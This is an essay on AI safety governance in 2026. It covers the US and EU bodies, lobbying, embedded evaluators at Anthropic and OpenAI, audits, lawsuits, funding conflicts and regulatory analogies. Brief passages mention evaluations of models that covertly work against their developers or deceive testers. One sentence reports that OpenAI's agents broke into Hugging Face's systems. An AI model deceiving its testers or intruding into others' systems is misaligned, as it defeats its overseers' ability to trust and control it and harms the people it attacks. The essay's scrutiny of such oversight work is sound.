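CAISI is "tiny", has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying The Information, says the administration planned to move three senior officials there. A House committee approved a bill in June that would write the centre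 into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until a bill like this becomes law, a president can rename the centre or change whom its staff report to without asking Congress.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful models, and a Code of Practice sets out how to meet them. The Commission's AI Office picked 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting in four working groups. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text in July 2025, about two months late.

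This was closer to the work of the ozone experts than to a lobbyist's model bill, though companies had plenty of influence. Developers got separate workshops with the chairs, which campaigners complained about. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from a compulsory list of risks to an optional one, which angered members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, although the Act's duties still apply to it.

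The Code's safety chapter makes developers of the most powerful models assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A company must report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, within five days if it causes a serious security breach, and within ten if it causes a death. The Code is much looser on the central question of how much risk is acceptable. It sets no numerical limit, and each company defines its own risk levels and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

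Europe's other standards are late. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for standards on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the legal requirements for these uses, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028, because companies could not tell exactly what they had to do.

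### Drafting the text and finding the votes

Drafting is the job AI safety does best. Within three years, its groups have sponsored bills in California, written a bill for the British Parliament and drafted a treaty. The Institute for Law & AI, where Bullock works, publishes detailed legal analysis of proposals such as the preemption clause in the June draft. Groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety lobby legislators.

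Fellowships place people in the offices that draft laws. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of fellows who spend a year or two in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In 2023, critics objected that its main funder, a foundation then called Open Philanthropy, had firm views on AI risk. That year Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia also helped pay for a small group of AI fellows in Congress, selected by a scientific association. Congress closed its own technical advisory office in 1995, so a senator's office with no technical staff may have to choose between an adviser paid by safety donors and one paid by the industry.

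AI safety groups find it easier to reach legislators than to mobilise voters. They can brief senators in Washington, but they have few organised supporters in those senators' states. ControlAI has recruited British MPs by meeting them, whereas Friends of the Earth got constituents to send MPs postcards.

### Checking compliance

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators work inside a company, on its equipment, and can see its unpublished models and records.

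Anthropic started with METR, six of whose employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face. Hugging Face hosts AI models, and OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in the summer.

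The value of the arrangement depends on what the evaluators may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, assessed how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove anything not already public. METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it printed a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

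Anthropic's reason is serious, because a safety group should not want to broadcast a method that doubles the speed of AI research. But a company with rivals would give the same reason anyway, and readers cannot tell whether the motive is safety or competition. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with four outside groups, listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ a good deal:

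| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff; no published results on models that are internal only |
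| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by trial and reward | METR sets its priorities within the run that OpenAI selected |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers; publishes some findings |

Transluce says its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Its staff can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model. An OpenAI board committee will get the full results, but the public will not see them. This restriction matters because the September letter to the Senate asked for tests before companies use a model internally.

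Apollo, by contrast, cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells its staff in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with employees whom the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

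Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows AI closely, thinks the programme is worth having but breaks Altman's promise. That seems right. Two years ago nobody outside these companies could examine their training runs. Apollo Research itself had warned in September, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

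SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House's accord on AI in September, which contained four commitments and no dates. The White House has since added a deadline, and the companies have agreed that by 31 December they will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary and set no date for completing an audit, so a company could meet the auditor pledge by signing a contract on 31 December.

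Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks who will audit the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules about who can do the work, but the question is fair. In the United States, a federal board inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and nobody does the same for firms that audit AI.

### Enforcing the law

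In the United States, the power to punish an AI company for breaking its safety commitments belongs mainly to state attorneys general. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's new law by releasing a coding model without the safeguards that its published safety plan required. OpenAI denied it. The group could only ask the attorney general to investigate.

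Families have had more success with ordinary lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had talked to its characters for months, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. By then Character.AI had barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued it.

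The lawsuits changed products without a new statute, and tobacco lawsuits also exposed documents the companies had hidden. But a private suit needs an injured person and a plausible account of who caused the injury. Both exist when a chatbot encourages a child to harm himself. When a model might help somebody make a biological weapon next year, nobody has been injured yet, so nobody can sue in time to prevent the harm. Settlements spare families a trial, but they also keep evidence private and set no precedent.

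The EU AI Office has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able, through this office, to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order changes, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The EU AI Act also creates a panel of up to 60 independent scientists who can formally alert the office to a dangerous model. In 2025 the office had about 125 staff for all its work on AI, including the most powerful models.

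### Who pays the testers

The British institute is the best funded of the public bodies, with about £66 million a year. Congress gave the American counterpart up to $10 million for 2024, a tenth of what AI companies' allies pledged to one political network the following year. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges (2026), who concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not.

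METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to models and free use of them. Gyges argues that this usage is worth millions of dollars and amounts to payment. It is certainly worth money, since METR uses it for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

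The same METR page lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which anyone can download. METR can study an open model without its developer's permission, but it can study a closed model before release only if the developer grants access.

Much of the money for AI safety research and advocacy comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its main backers are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Gyges reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient had paid for. He suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits he cannot prove it. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who also invested early in Anthropic, is another large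 donor to the field. The Future of Life Institute depends less on these donors because it received a very large gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum.

Funding can make a result harder to trust without changing it. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, with funding from OpenAI, which also got access to most of the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score. Epoch apologised for not having been more open. Nothing suggests that the score was false, but outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that it had not trained on the problems.

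### Too few members, too little power, or too close to industry?

People who think these institutions are inadequate disagree about why. Some say that AI safety has plenty of experts but hardly any members, and the evidence supports them. No AI safety group has close to the 56 chapters that the anti-smoking group GASP had within three years. Consumer Reports and Common Cause, which have large memberships, signed the September letter to the Senate, but few of their members joined because of AI.

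AI safety's lack of members explains much of what happened in the state capitals. California legislators dropped the audit and cut the fines at companies' request, with little to fear from voters who cared about either. By contrast, the men who negotiated the Clean Air Act in 1970 knew the public was watching. But members would not have given METR a right to see OpenAI's models, and the Townsend clubs, which had many members, had no one who could defend their pension figures.

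Others argue that AI safety's institutions lack legal authority, and the evidence is strongest for this view. METR depends on Anthropic's consent, Transluce on OpenAI's, and the White House accord on that of all its participants. The UK institute has money and skilled staff, but no statute obliges companies to give it their models. The EU AI Office and the attorneys general do have legal authority, but the attorneys general employ few people who could judge whether a model is trying to deceive its testers. So the people who can test a model and the people who can punish its maker mostly work for different organisations, and no law makes the testers' findings binding on anyone. In the Clean Air Act, Congress gave the EPA responsibility for both testing and enforcement, and let citizens sue if it neglected either. The Illinois audit will bring testers and enforcers slightly closer from 2028,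 when a state official will be able to request a redacted copy of the findings.

The most hostile critics say that the testers speak for the industry. Gyges points to METR's shared donors and to a research centre where it works alongside employees of AI companies, and objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. To its credit, METR has disclosed its staff's social ties to AI companies, but those ties remain. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work, and says The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

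But METR's public criticism of Anthropic suggests that it is not the company's mouthpiece. In February, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that there was very little danger of its models running AI research on their own with catastrophic results. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the argument did not adequately support this conclusion. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In November, METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators was 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

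The tobacco companies' research council, which spent decades paying scientists to keep the link between smoking and cancer in doubt, did nothing of this kind. The evidence so far suggests that dependence affects the evaluators' access and what they can show the public more than what they conclude. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR their best internal models for a joint assessment earlier in 2026, and that each approved what non-public information could appear. Dependence could still come to affect conclusions, because evaluators who expect to negotiate next year's access have a reason to be tactful this year. If tact led them to leave something out, outsiders would probably never know. A legal right of entry would weaken this pressure, so evaluators are suspected of capture partly because they have little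 authority.

### Where tobacco and clean air stop helping

The institutions that campaigners against smoking and dirty air relied on had time to do their work. Twenty-two years passed between the Surgeon General's first report on smoking and the one on second-hand smoke, and tobacco changed little in that time. Alcohol affected drivers in 2004 as it had affected those studied in Grand Rapids in 1962, so American states could adopt the blood-alcohol limit that Britain had chosen in 1967. A computing threshold for AI, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, becomes outdated in a year or two.

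If METR's estimate is about right, the problem is getting worse. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force. At twice the old pace, Anthropic's models would improve as much in that time as they used to in three years. The estimate covers only one company and well-specified tasks, and the true pace could be much lower, but a regulator who began work today would still have to plan for the possibility that the estimate is roughly right.

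The other large difference is that there is no agreed way to measure the danger from AI. In 1970 federal health scientists could tell the Senate how far car emissions had to fall, and a General Motors vice president later broadly accepted their estimates. AI has no equivalent quantity to cut. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons. It reports critics' objections that experts disagree about AI's risks and that the technology develops fast and unpredictably. Both objections apply at least as well to a comparison with tobacco. Hatz defends such comparisons anyway, because it is useful to find out that an old policy would fail for AI.

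The lack of a measure of how dangerous a model is limits some kinds of law more than others. Cities had no-smoking sections years before the strongest evidence on second-hand smoke, because a council can require them without knowing what dose is harmful. Similarly, a legislature can require audits, incident reports and a right of entry for inspectors without knowing how dangerous a model is. But to ban a model, it has to set a threshold, and a company whose model is over the threshold will challenge the basis for it in court.

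The ozone treaty is a closer precedent for AI safety than tobacco or clean air, since its members set their first limit while the science was unsettled and tightened it as the experts reported back. They could do that because everyone agreed to count tonnes of CFCs, and because about two dozen companies made them. Even fewer companies train the most advanced AI, but their models can be copied onto any large enough group of chips.
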